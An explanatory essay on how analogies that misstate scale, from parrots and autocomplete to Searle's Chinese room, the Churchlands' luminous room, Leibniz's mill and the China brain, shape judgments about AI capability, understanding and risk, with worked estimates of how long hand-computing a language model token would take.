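# How analogies that misstate scale shape judgments about AI capability and risk

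## How an analogy can misrepresent scale

People often explain artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with something they already know. Writers have likened chatbots to parrots, autocomplete and search engines, and others have called AI the new electricity. Philosophers have pictured a thinking machine as a man following rules in a room. These comparisons affect what people expect AI systems to do and how much they worry about them. Many also change the scale, so that one bird or one man stands in for a system with hundreds of billions of parameters. This change doesn't always affect the conclusion people draw, but some conclusions depend on it entirely.

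The same image can lead people to opposite conclusions about AI. A popular cartoon of the early 2020s drew the language model behind a chatbot as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also called markets and democracies shoggoths, and Farrell took the comparison to show that language models are "nothing new". *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 analogies for AI, lists the shoggoth under "alien", and a reader who pictures an alien will conclude nearly the opposite. The computer scientist Boaz Barak joked in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) that the image suits everybody because nobody knows what a shoggoth is, so each reader can take it to mean whatever they already thought AI was.

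### Source, target and what carries across

An analogy has a source, the familiar thing it starts from, and a target, the thing someone wants to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument from analogy usually starts from known similarities between the source and the target and concludes that a further feature of the source probably belongs to the target too. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life, as the Earth does, because they also orbit the sun and turn on an axis. The conclusion of such an argument is never certain, and according to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet found an acceptable general rule for when these arguments succeed.

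In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse divided an analogy into three parts, using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates them by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. Mass belongs to the positive analogy because both have it, while colour belongs to the negative analogy because only the balls have it. The neutral analogy contains possible similarities that haven't been settled yet, such as whether the two behave alike in some detail of their collisions. Research consists largely of finding out whether these belong to the positive or negative analogy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which matched hydrogen, with its one electron, very well. When physicists applied the same model to atoms with more than one electron, the neutral analogies turned out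 to be negative.

People easily overlook size when they interpret an analogy. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner explained this by proposing that people discard the attributes of the objects (yellow, hot, large) and keep the relations between them, especially relations that form a connected system. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else, and the comparison works even though the two differ enormously in size. Likewise, 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4, and the analogy is just as good with 200 and 400 in place of 2 and 4.

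Gentner's main example compares the atom to the solar system. Gravity attracts the sun and planet with a force F = Gm₁m₂/R², and the electric force between nucleus and electron has the same form, F = kq₁q₂/R², where R is the distance between the two bodies, m is mass and q is charge. So "the planet revolves around the sun because the sun attracts it" carries over to an object more than twenty powers of ten smaller. "The sun is more massive than the planet" also carries over, because it belongs to that system of relations, but "the sun is hotter than the planet" does not. An analogy can therefore preserve proportions within the source without preserving its absolute size. Gentner adds in a footnote that "large" tacitly means large for its kind, since a large star and a large mouse are very different sizes, so a listener can apply the word to the new object without carrying over the original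 magnitude.

This theory describes how people read analogies, but it is a poor guide to which analogies deserve belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Because it is frozen, present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so the closer match supports the weaker conclusion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on analogy, calls the ideas people carry over "candidate inferences", which they still have to check against what they know of the target.

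The same entry reports that people rarely think of a structurally apt comparison unless it also resembles the case on the surface. In one experiment, participants had to argue a point by analogy, and a film they had already seen contained a suitable parallel. Seventy percent used the film when it looked similar to their case, compared with 30 percent when only the structure matched. This may partly explain why a machine that produces speech reminds people of a bird that does.

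Hesse proposed that an analogy fails if the source and target turn out to differ in an essential property, meaning roughly one with a close causal link to their known likenesses. Critics replied that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw, and this is plainly right about size. Engineers learn a good deal about a ship's hull by towing a 1:100 model through a tank. The model's shape carries over directly to the ship, but engineers cannot multiply the model's water resistance by 100 to get the ship's. As *Models in Science* explains, the two resistances have a complicated nonlinear relation that takes a separate study to work out.

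A scale-distorting analogy, then, is an analogy whose source differs from its target by a large factor in size, speed, number of parts or amount of learning, where the factor may affect the conclusion. The phrase is a descriptive label and not an established technical term. In Hesse's terms the difference itself is usually no secret and sits in the negative analogy, since everyone knows that a parrot is smaller than a data centre. What remains open is whether the difference matters. An image can alter scale in five ways:

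- **Number of parts:** one man or one bird stands for a network with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers.
- **Speed:** a person working with pencil and paper stands for a machine that does the same steps vastly faster.
- **Physical size:** a building that a visitor can walk around in stands for a brain or a chip.
- **Amount of learning:** an animal that has picked up a few phrases stands for a system trained on trillions of words.
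- **Level of description:** an account of single arithmetic steps stands for an account of what the whole system does.

An analogy can also overstate the scale of AI. Barak discusses an argument that because human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, a model with a "brain" three times as large as a human's would compare to people as people do to chimpanzees. The conclusion rests entirely on that one ratio. Barak objects that intelligence consists of many skills, which improved together in human evolution but need not do so in machines.

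### What a large language model is

Most of the disputed analogies describe large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of a word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

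Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, but most withhold some or all of the training data and the full recipe, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception and a convenient example, because it documents nearly everything about a family of six models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, which fill 758 gigabytes, and a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens. Only about 23 billion parameters process any one token, because the designers divided most of the network's layers into many small sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each token through a handful of them.

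In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text, in this case 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Some of this text is synthetic, and the team's own pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of such text for the model family. A shorter middle stage continues next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material and increases the amount of text the model can process at once to 512,000 tokens.

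An analogy that describes only pretraining leaves out post-training, which changes what the model is optimised to do. The K2-Horizon team trained separate copies of the model for five kinds of work, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a program scored the outcome, and the training procedure adjusted the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the copies into one model and finished with a round of training on worked examples.

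The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describe Korean models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Chinese model that can take in a million tokens at a time.

| Report | Total parameters | Active per token | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 7.1 trillion |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | 250 billion | 15 billion | 10 trillion |
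| *K2-Horizon* (largest model) | 375 billion | 23 billion | 15.1 trillion |
| *A.X K2 Technical Report* | 688 billion | 33 billion | about 8.2 trillion |
| *DeepSeek-V4* (Pro version) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion |

From the smallest of these models to the largest, total parameters grow by a factor of 100, active parameters by about 17 and training text by less than five. The difference in scale therefore depends on what is counted, and anyone correcting an analogy for scale has to say which count matters to the conclusion.

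The level of description matters as much as any count, because a model that is only slightly better at predicting text can be much better at a particular task. Barak compares two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, one with 13 billion parameters and one with 175 billion. By Barak's rough conversion, the smaller model guesses the next token with a probability of 14 percent and the larger with 17.7 percent. When subtracting three-digit numbers, the smaller was right 9.2 percent of the time and the larger 94.2 percent. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who had only the prediction figures would have had little reason to expect the gap in arithmetic. Barak picked a striking task, and many abilities improve more gradually.

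### Four questions and two kinds of claim

People use images of AI to judge what a system can do, whether it understands anything, whether it is conscious, and how dangerous it is. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A system might do dangerous things without being conscious, or solve hard problems without understanding them in the sense philosophers care about.

Readers routinely take the parrot and autocomplete analogies as verdicts on what AI can do, although the Institute for Law & AI classes them as analogies for how it works. The institute's list of 55 analogies has separate categories for what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what side effects it has. Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation, described the result in *Blinded by Analogies*, an essay from the early months of ChatGPT. Users who pictured a logical robot asked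 for facts and got made-up answers, stated confidently. Users who thought of autocomplete or a parrot expected little creative help, though the system turned out to be good at generating ideas. Mollick granted that autocomplete and the parrot describe the mechanism correctly, but users were wrong to infer the system's abilities from it.

One remedy is to choose words that describe a system's ability without making a claim about its inner state. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a proposal by the researcher Melanie Mitchell to say that a system's output contains the answer, rather than that the system "knows the answer". However, a reader may take the modest wording as a sign of modest ability. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) instead credits recent models with real reasoning but leaves open whether they fully understand the concepts involved.

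The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how different the questions can be. The hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, produced a proof 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. The proof settles a question about ability, at least for a mathematician and a model working together.

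De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof ought to give people insight and that this one does not. Their complaint concerns what human readers understand, so it does not count against the AI's ability and is little guide to the AI's own understanding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, treated the same proof as a warning. He compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is short of weapons grade but made by a process that may go further (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). That is a claim about danger, and it depends on a premise the proof does not supply, that the same methods will work for building better AI. The proof also has no obvious bearing on consciousness.

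Correcting an analogy's scale helps with some claims more than others. A capability prediction is a claim about which tasks a system will or won't manage, and results can confirm or refute it. If someone predicts that a system will fail at a task because a parrot could never do it, pointing out how much training the system actually had undercuts the prediction, since ability can depend on scale, as it did with subtraction. Testing is still needed to find out whether the system succeeds.

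An in-principle claim says that a certain kind of system could never have some property, however large or fast it became, so citing a figure such as 15 trillion tokens does not contradict it. Correcting the scale can still show where the belief came from. If the claim seemed obvious only because the analogy suggested something small and slow, it needs another argument, and any such argument has to be answered separately. The exception is an in-principle claim about performance, which a single success refutes. One example is the claim that no language model could ever help to prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove.

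People can use the same analogy to make a testable prediction or to express a view that experiments can't test in the same way, and they switch between the two. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) deals with this by treating the parrot comparison as the hypothesis that statistics about which tokens occur together, along with surface patterns such as those of syntax, can ultimately explain a model's behaviour. Experiments can count against that hypothesis, but not in the same way against the view that a model understands nothing, whatever it does. Yudkowsky's uranium comparison also makes a prediction, that the methods behind the proof will probably carry over to AI research. How well AI systems perform at AI research will count for or against it.

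## The Chinese room and the speed of working by hand

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough, by itself, to make a computer understand a language. This became the best-known claim about what AI can or cannot do in principle. To support it, Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The thought experiment replaces a fast machine with a slow human. Critics have objected to the slowness for decades, and language models now make it possible to work out how slow the man would be.

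### The man and the rule book

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Readers know he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the computer literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) proposed testing this idea by imagining what it would be like to do the computer's job.

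Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for which symbols to hand back in response to which others. The rules identify symbols by shape alone. Unknown to Searle, the people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions about it, and the symbols he returns as answers. The rules are so good that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He also gets English stories and questions, which he answers in the ordinary way. To the people outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but Searle understands the English and none of the Chinese. A computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so the rules can't make it understand Chinese either.

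People had worked through programs by hand before Searle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for playing chess in 1948. A person followed written instructions without needing to know the rules of chess, or even that the symbols stood for chess moves. Searle based an argument on the same arrangement, treating the person's ignorance as evidence about the machine.

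### The argument from syntax and semantics

The story of the room supports only one step of a more general argument. Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), set it out roughly as follows:

1. Computer programs are purely formal. They say what to do with symbols on the basis of their form (syntax), whatever the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, and words mean something to the people who use them (semantics).
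3. Syntax is not the same thing as semantics, and it is not enough to produce semantics.
4. Therefore, a program is not the same thing as a mind, and it is not enough to produce one.

The first premise relies on the fact that one program can run on many kinds of hardware. Searle's example is a computer made of old beer cans, strung together with wires and powered by windmills. Most people already accept the second premise. The argument depends most on the third. Searle uses the room to support it, because the man has all the syntax anyone could give him and still doesn't know what a single symbol means.

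Searle's second defense of the third premise doesn't depend on how slowly the man works. Suppose the man decides that the symbols stand for chess moves, while someone looking through the window reads them as stock market predictions. Nothing in the symbols makes one interpretation correct, so Searle concluded that their meaning has to come from somewhere else. Many philosophers agree but think a computer's states can have meaning. On their view, a state gets its meaning from its causal connections to other states of the same system or to things in the world, and a running computer has many connections of both kinds.

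Searle's conclusion is narrower than people often suppose. He thought that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines, and he left open whether a thinking machine could be made of silicon. He argued against "strong AI", the view that anything running the right program must have a mind. He extended the argument to neural networks, which were attracting new interest in 1990. Networks do many calculations at once, but an ordinary computer, or a man with a rule book, can do the same calculations one at a time.

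Searle assumed from the start that the man's answers were perfect, so the argument doesn't predict that AI will fail at any task, and better performance can't refute it. An AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis without contradicting it. The philosopher Paul Thagard nevertheless held in 2013 that self-driving cars had refuted the Chinese room, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People make the opposite mistake when they cite the room as a reason to expect little of AI.

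The argument is also no reason to worry less about the dangers of AI. In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a running program can really control an oil refinery or guide nuclear missiles. Searle agreed that a robot run by beer cans could, in principle, behave exactly like a person without having any mental states. So on Searle's view, a machine that understands nothing could still do whatever harm a person could do.

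### The systems reply

Searle called the systems reply perhaps the most common objection. Its supporters agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but point out that he is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the stock of symbols and the paper where he tracks his work. They compare him to a computer's central processor and argue that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system.

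Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some supporters answered that the man would now contain two subsystems, one for each language. Searle thought the two were hardly comparable, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle".

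The philosopher David Cole answered by imagining a longer conversation, in which people ask the room in Chinese how tall it is, where it lives and what it had for breakfast. The replies won't describe Searle's height, home or breakfast, and his beliefs and personality won't affect them. If the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, even after he has memorised the rules. In that case, we couldn't infer from Searle's ignorance of Chinese that the other mind doesn't understand it.

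Cole seems right that the man's ignorance doesn't show that the system is ignorant, because wholes often have properties that their parts lack. But as Searle complained, this gives no positive reason to think that the system does understand. With Turing's chess program, for example, it would be odd to deny that the worker and the instructions together play chess, even if the worker has never heard of the game. But the two sides disagree about whether playing chess this way involves any understanding.

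In their reflection on *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Hofstadter and Dennett (1981) objected that nobody could memorise such a program, since people struggle to memorise even a paragraph and the program would fill millions, if not billions, of pages. They accused Searle of passing over this difference in scale because a reader who noticed it would see that nearly all of the understanding had to be in the pages and almost none in the man. They also noted that Searle had switched programs without saying so, from one like Schank's, which a person might work through by hand in days, weeks or months of very boring work, to one that could pass for a native speaker on any subject.

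In making this case, Hofstadter and Dennett misquoted Searle five times. Searle had written that it seemed implausible for a person together with "bits of paper" to understand Chinese, and they changed the phrase to "a few slips of paper". Dennett apologised in the 1982 exchange, but suggested that readers instead picture the man with the Library of Congress and its staff. Searle replied that he had always assumed a very large amount of paper and that the amount made no difference, because a system the size of the Library of Congress still had no way of attaching meaning to its symbols.

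Searle could fairly use that answer to defend his third premise, which doesn't refer to size. But he had also relied on how absurd the systems reply sounds, and the answer doesn't defend that. A system made up of a man and some bits of paper sounds much less capable of understanding Chinese than one made up of a man and a national library.

### How long one token would take

In the early 1980s neither side could count the steps, because no program came close to passing for a native speaker. People can now count them for real models. Weights Press's *The Chinese Room* gives instructions for running GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, with pencil, paper and a calculator. The model's 117 million parameters fill eighty volumes, or about 58,000 pages.

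The worker looks up the code number of each token in the incoming text and copies out the list of 768 numbers for that token. The worker then puts these lists through twelve rounds of calculation. Each round involves combining every list with those of earlier tokens, multiplying the results by thousands of pages of parameters and adding up the products. Finally, the worker compares the last list with all 40,478 entries in the model's vocabulary and takes the entry with the highest score as the next token.

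This is rather different from the rule book Searle described. The instructions fit on a few pages, and almost everything else is numbers that came from training. No rule connects one particular word with another, and the books don't list every possible question with its answer, as in another arrangement philosophers have imagined. But the worker can follow the instructions without understanding any language, so Searle was right that one person could, in principle, run a neural network by hand.

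GPT-1 needs about 116 million multiplications for one token, or roughly one for each parameter, and nearly every multiplication comes with an addition. By the same reasoning, a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion multiply-and-add steps per token. If a person takes five seconds over each step, then one token takes

8 × 10⁹ steps × 5 seconds = 4 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 1,270 years

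without any sleep or breaks. A question and answer that came to 40 tokens between them would take about 51,000 years. Hofstadter and Dennett had joked that the room would produce one answer per century "with luck", which was far too optimistic.

A machine that produces 100 tokens a second does the same work about four trillion times faster. It produces 500 tokens in the time the human worker takes to finish the first multiplication.

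The number that matters here is how many parameters the model uses for each token, which for K2-Horizon is much smaller than the total.

| Model | Steps per token | Unbroken work per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 116 million | 18 years |
| A model with 8 billion parameters | 8 billion | 1,270 years |
| K2-Horizon (largest model) | 23 billion | 3,640 years |
| GPT-3 (largest version) | 175 billion | 27,700 years |

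Someone on an internet forum estimated that running a model with 8 billion parameters by hand would take 35,000 working years per token. That is about 27 times as long as the roughly 1,300 years it would take at one step per parameter and five seconds per step, without breaks. The forum estimate also allows five seconds per step, but it assumes 50 billion steps because it counts two multiply-and-add steps for each parameter and leaves generous room for other calculations. One step per parameter is closer for a short text, since a multiplication and its addition together make a single step. The difference in steps accounts for a factor of about six. The remaining factor of more than four comes from using working years of 2,000 hours instead of full years of almost 8,800.

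It is easy to make arithmetic mistakes with numbers this large. Weights Press assumes that a person can do 5,760 multiplications in an eight-hour day, and says that one token of GPT-1 would take 201 days. But a token requires 116 million multiplications, which would take about 20,100 days, or 55 years. A reply of twenty words would therefore take around 1,100 years, not the eleven that Weights Press gives.

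Searle's man would have to memorise the same books. At 2,000 numbers to a page, 8 billion parameters fill four million pages, or about 5,500 volumes, so "millions" of pages was a good guess.

Searle asked what it would be like to do the computer's work, and readers can easily imagine an afternoon of sorting symbols. At the true scale, no one would live to see the first token. Producing it would take about 140 people working 2,000 hours a year for forty years, and each of them would see less than one percent of the calculations. Searle could reply that the man in the story never dies or tires. That is a fair reply in a thought experiment, but the less the man resembles us, the less reason we have to trust our sense of what he would understand.

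The worker also sees the system at an unhelpful level of description. One multiplication has nothing to do with hamburgers, but neither does one nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain.

### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who drew heavily on neuroscience, answered Searle in the same issue of *Scientific American*. Churchland and Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?*, constructed an argument with the same form as his but with a conclusion that everyone now knows to be false. Its steps match Searle's one by one:

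1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance, or brightness.
3. Forces are not the same thing as luminance, and they are not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore, electricity and magnetism are not the same thing as light, and they are not enough to produce it.

They imagined a critic making this argument shortly after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. To support the third premise, the critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so it should produce light. But the room stays pitch black, and the critic finds it inconceivable that just moving forces around could produce light.

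Maxwell could answer that the man moves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly. Visible light oscillates roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ times a second, while a man can wave a magnet perhaps once a second. At that rate, the wave would be about 300,000 kilometres long, compared with less than a thousandth of a millimetre for visible light. The critic might reply that frequency is irrelevant because, on Maxwell's own theory, the room already contains everything essential to light. Maxwell could then insist that the room does contain light, of a kind too feeble for human eyes to detect. He would be right, but people in the 1860s would have laughed at the claim.

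The missing light therefore doesn't refute Maxwell's theory. According to the Churchlands, Maxwell could only point out that the third premise assumed what the critic had to prove, that the experiment showed nothing either way, and that settling what light is would take more research. They thought defenders of AI should give Searle the same answer. The room may look "semantically dark", but people understood too little about meaning to conclude anything from that.

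The Churchlands nevertheless agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese. They also doubted that conventional programs, which manipulate symbols according to rules, would ever produce a thinking machine, because such programs did poorly at tasks that brains do quickly. They had more hope for networks built somewhat like the brain. They objected only to Searle's claim to have settled the matter by reasoning alone.

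Searle replied that the two cases aren't alike. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physicists can use them to explain light. Formal symbols have no physical effects of their own, so no future research could discover that they produce meaning. The hardware that runs a program does have physical effects, but supporters of strong AI can't appeal to those, because they hold that the hardware doesn't matter. Dennett and others have answered that strong AI is a claim about running programs. A running program organises what the hardware does, and they think this organisation could give a machine a mind.

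The comparison with light has another weakness. Physics explains why frequency affects whether a person sees light, since human eyes respond only to a narrow range of wavelengths. Nobody has a similar theory of why understanding would become noticeable only above a certain number of steps per second. The luminous room shows that an argument of Searle's form can lead to a false conclusion when a process is slowed down enough, but it gives no evidence that Searle's own conclusion is false.

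### Does a thinker have to be fast?

Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", meaning a thought experiment built to draw out a particular intuitive verdict, and he came to think that speed was a large part of what was wrong with it. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), he argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't keep up with its surroundings can't look after itself. He imagined two machines running the same program, one a million times slower than the other. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world, and Dennett was willing to say that only the fast one literally has a mind.

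Dennett thought that speed matters relative to the environment, and that nothing mysterious happens above a certain speed. In a world where everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. Searle had claimed that the computer has nothing the man lacks, but the computer is faster. If Dennett is right, someone could accept that the room has no mind and still hold that a fast computer running the same program has one, so Searle's argument about the room doesn't extend to the computer.

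Dennett suspected that electronic computers might never be fast enough. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times more than the parallel computers of the time. He was prepared to bet that anything as quick and clever in the real world as C-3PO from *Star Wars* would have an organic brain. Language models now converse at human speed on electronic hardware, so his worry looks less serious for conversation, but his bet also covered moving around and acting.

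According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed with Dennett in 1989, holding that even extreme slowness violates no necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that Searle's main claim was about understanding, not quick-wittedness. If we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

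This seems a better account of understanding than Dennett's. A letter is no less intelligent for taking months to arrive, and a program's answers are just as good if it gives them more slowly. Dennett's point holds for practical abilities, such as driving a car or holding a conversation in real time, and these are what matter for judging what a system can do in the world.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a different point in 1997, about the people who judge the room. He argued that a man waving a magnet slows electromagnetic waves until we no longer see them as light, and that Searle similarly slowed mental computation until we no longer think of it as understanding, which is normally much faster. Someone could test this psychological claim by describing a fast room to one group of people and a slow room to another, and comparing their verdicts.

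Churchland and Churchland report that Searle considered speed strictly irrelevant, because a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. In another exchange in The New York Review of Books, in 1995, Searle answered *Fast Thinking*. He said that Dennett had assumed that anything that behaves as if it had a mind must have one, and that the room was supposed to challenge this assumption.

Searle may well be right that speed is irrelevant to whether something understands, and Maudlin's argument supports him. If so, speed shouldn't affect our judgment of whether something understands. But if Pinker is right, the room strikes people as mindless partly because it is slow, which would make their reaction weaker evidence for Searle's third premise.

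Even if the slowness of working by hand makes our intuition about the room unreliable, it would not follow that the room understands Chinese. An unreliable intuition may still be correct, and anyone who thinks the system does understand needs a separate argument. Searle's chess and stock-market example is also unaffected, since it would apply just as well to a machine that did four trillion steps in the time a person takes to do one.

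### The room after ChatGPT

As late as 2001, the researcher Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room as useless because a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker was so far off that it was science fiction. That objection has since disappeared, as has one about speed that the roboticist Rodney Brooks used in a 2002 book. Brooks argued that a person would need many decades to follow the rules, and that nobody could draw conclusions about a computer from a version of it "slowed down by factors of billions".

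In *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, written about a year after ChatGPT appeared, Brooks admitted that the chatbot had met the challenge in his 2002 argument. He asked it a question in Chinese about the artist Ai Weiwei, and Chinese speakers told him the answer was perfectly good. Brooks had been right that the rules would be enormous. By his count they came to 175 billion numbers, and a person would need nearly 28,000 years to work through them for each token. But ChatGPT ran at the speed of human conversation, so by that argument he no longer had any reason to deny that it understood Chinese.

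Brooks still denied that the machine understands, because he thinks a machine can't understand language as people do without some grounding in the physical world. The same concern underlies a well-known argument about an octopus that eavesdrops on human conversations. Searle would have agreed that the machine doesn't understand, but not that grounding would help, because he held that a camera attached to the room would only give the man more symbols to process. Brooks admitted that his old and new positions were inconsistent and that he didn't yet know how to fix them.

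Brooks's view of whether the machine understood didn't change once it became fast, even though the objection from slowness no longer applied. He is only one person, but slowness can't have been his whole reason for doubting that a program understands.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now also discusses language models. Schank's programmers wrote their program by hand, and its short answers about restaurants rarely surprised them, whereas a language model can produce many pages of text that surprise the people who built it. The encyclopedia mentions the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who argued in 2023 that chatbots understand some things the way people understand quantum mechanics, well enough to make predictions but without any deep grasp of why the equations are as they are.

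The entry also describes asking ChatGPT about itself in 2024. The chatbot first said that it understood English and explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". When asked about Searle, it said that his argument did apply to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. The entry takes this inconsistency as a sign that such systems were "not there yet", although developers might fix it. The inconsistency is weak evidence either way, because a developer could use post-training to make the same model give either answer.

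The encyclopedia raises a more serious difficulty for Searle. If a thought experiment could show that a system doesn't really understand, even when it uses language as well as people do in every situation, then real understanding would be untestable and would add nothing to anything we use language for. Searle had already answered a similar objection in 1980. He said the question was what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

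## Mills, nations and lookup tables as pictures of a mind

Searle's room slows a computer to the speed of one man. Other writers changed the size or number of a mind's parts. In 1714 the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a thinking machine as big as a mill. In the twentieth century several writers imagined replacing brain cells with people, and in 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a list. People sometimes dismiss language models as machines of that kind, so it matters how long the list would have to be.

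### Leibniz's mill

Leibniz asked readers of his *Monadology* to imagine a machine that can think and perceive, then enlarge it, keeping its proportions, until they could walk into it as they would a mill. Inside they would find parts pushing other parts, but nothing that explains a perception. He concluded that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

Crane, in *Leibniz and the Problem of Consciousness*, explains that Leibniz used "perception" to mean something closer to thought, some of it unconscious, than to seeing or hearing. Leibniz defined it as the representation of many things within a single simple thing. In the reconstruction given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Philosophy of Mind*, whatever perceives has to be truly one thing, and matter is endlessly divisible. A machine therefore can't perceive by this definition,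 whatever its size, and the visit to the mill only illustrates a conclusion Leibniz had already reached. Duncan, in *Leibniz’s Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, finds a different argument in the passage, that we can't conceive how shapes and motions could combine to produce thought, so they don't. This argument needs no special definition of perception. Lodge (2014), in *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, points out that the mill adds no premise to Leibniz's reasoning and only makes vivid what a machine contains that could explain perception.

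Leibniz thought the change of size made no difference. In a 1702 letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, he wrote that we would learn no more if our eyes were sharp enough to see the smallest parts of a body, because a mill differs from a finer machine only by "greater and less". Enlarging a machine in proportion does preserve the number and arrangement of its parts. But it also puts the visitor among those parts, where they can see one wheel turning another but can't easily see what the whole machine is doing. Even in a real mill, someone who looked at one wheel at a time wouldn't see that the mill grinds flour.

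The usual reply is that Leibniz assumed what he had to prove. If perception is mechanical, then the parts pushing one another explain it, and the visitor has seen the explanation without recognising it. Crane illustrates this with a comparison from Searle. If you could walk around inside a water molecule, you would find nothing that explains why water is wet, yet water's molecular structure does explain it. This reply removes Leibniz's reason for saying that a machine can't perceive, but it gives no reason to think that one can. Nobody can yet explain conscious experience in terms of nerve cells the way scientists explain wetness in terms of molecules.

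### The China brain

In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium doing small calculations. Each receives binary numbers from a neighbour, works on them and passes the result to someone else. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero decides that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

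According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers came up with similar examples in the 1970s, apparently independently, as objections to functionalism. Functionalism is the theory that something is a pain or a belief because of its causes and effects, not what it is made of. In 1974 Lawrence Davis imagined a giant robot run by office workers with telephones, organised so that it met every functionalist condition for being in pain. Four years later Block used the whole population of China. Each citizen has a list of phone numbers and calls everyone on it whenever their own phone rings. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters, and it matches the pattern of firing nerve cells in the brain of someone in pain. If functionalism is true, the nation should be in pain, even if no citizen is. Block found that hard to believe, but some functionalists, including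 Dennett, have accepted that such a nation would have a mind.

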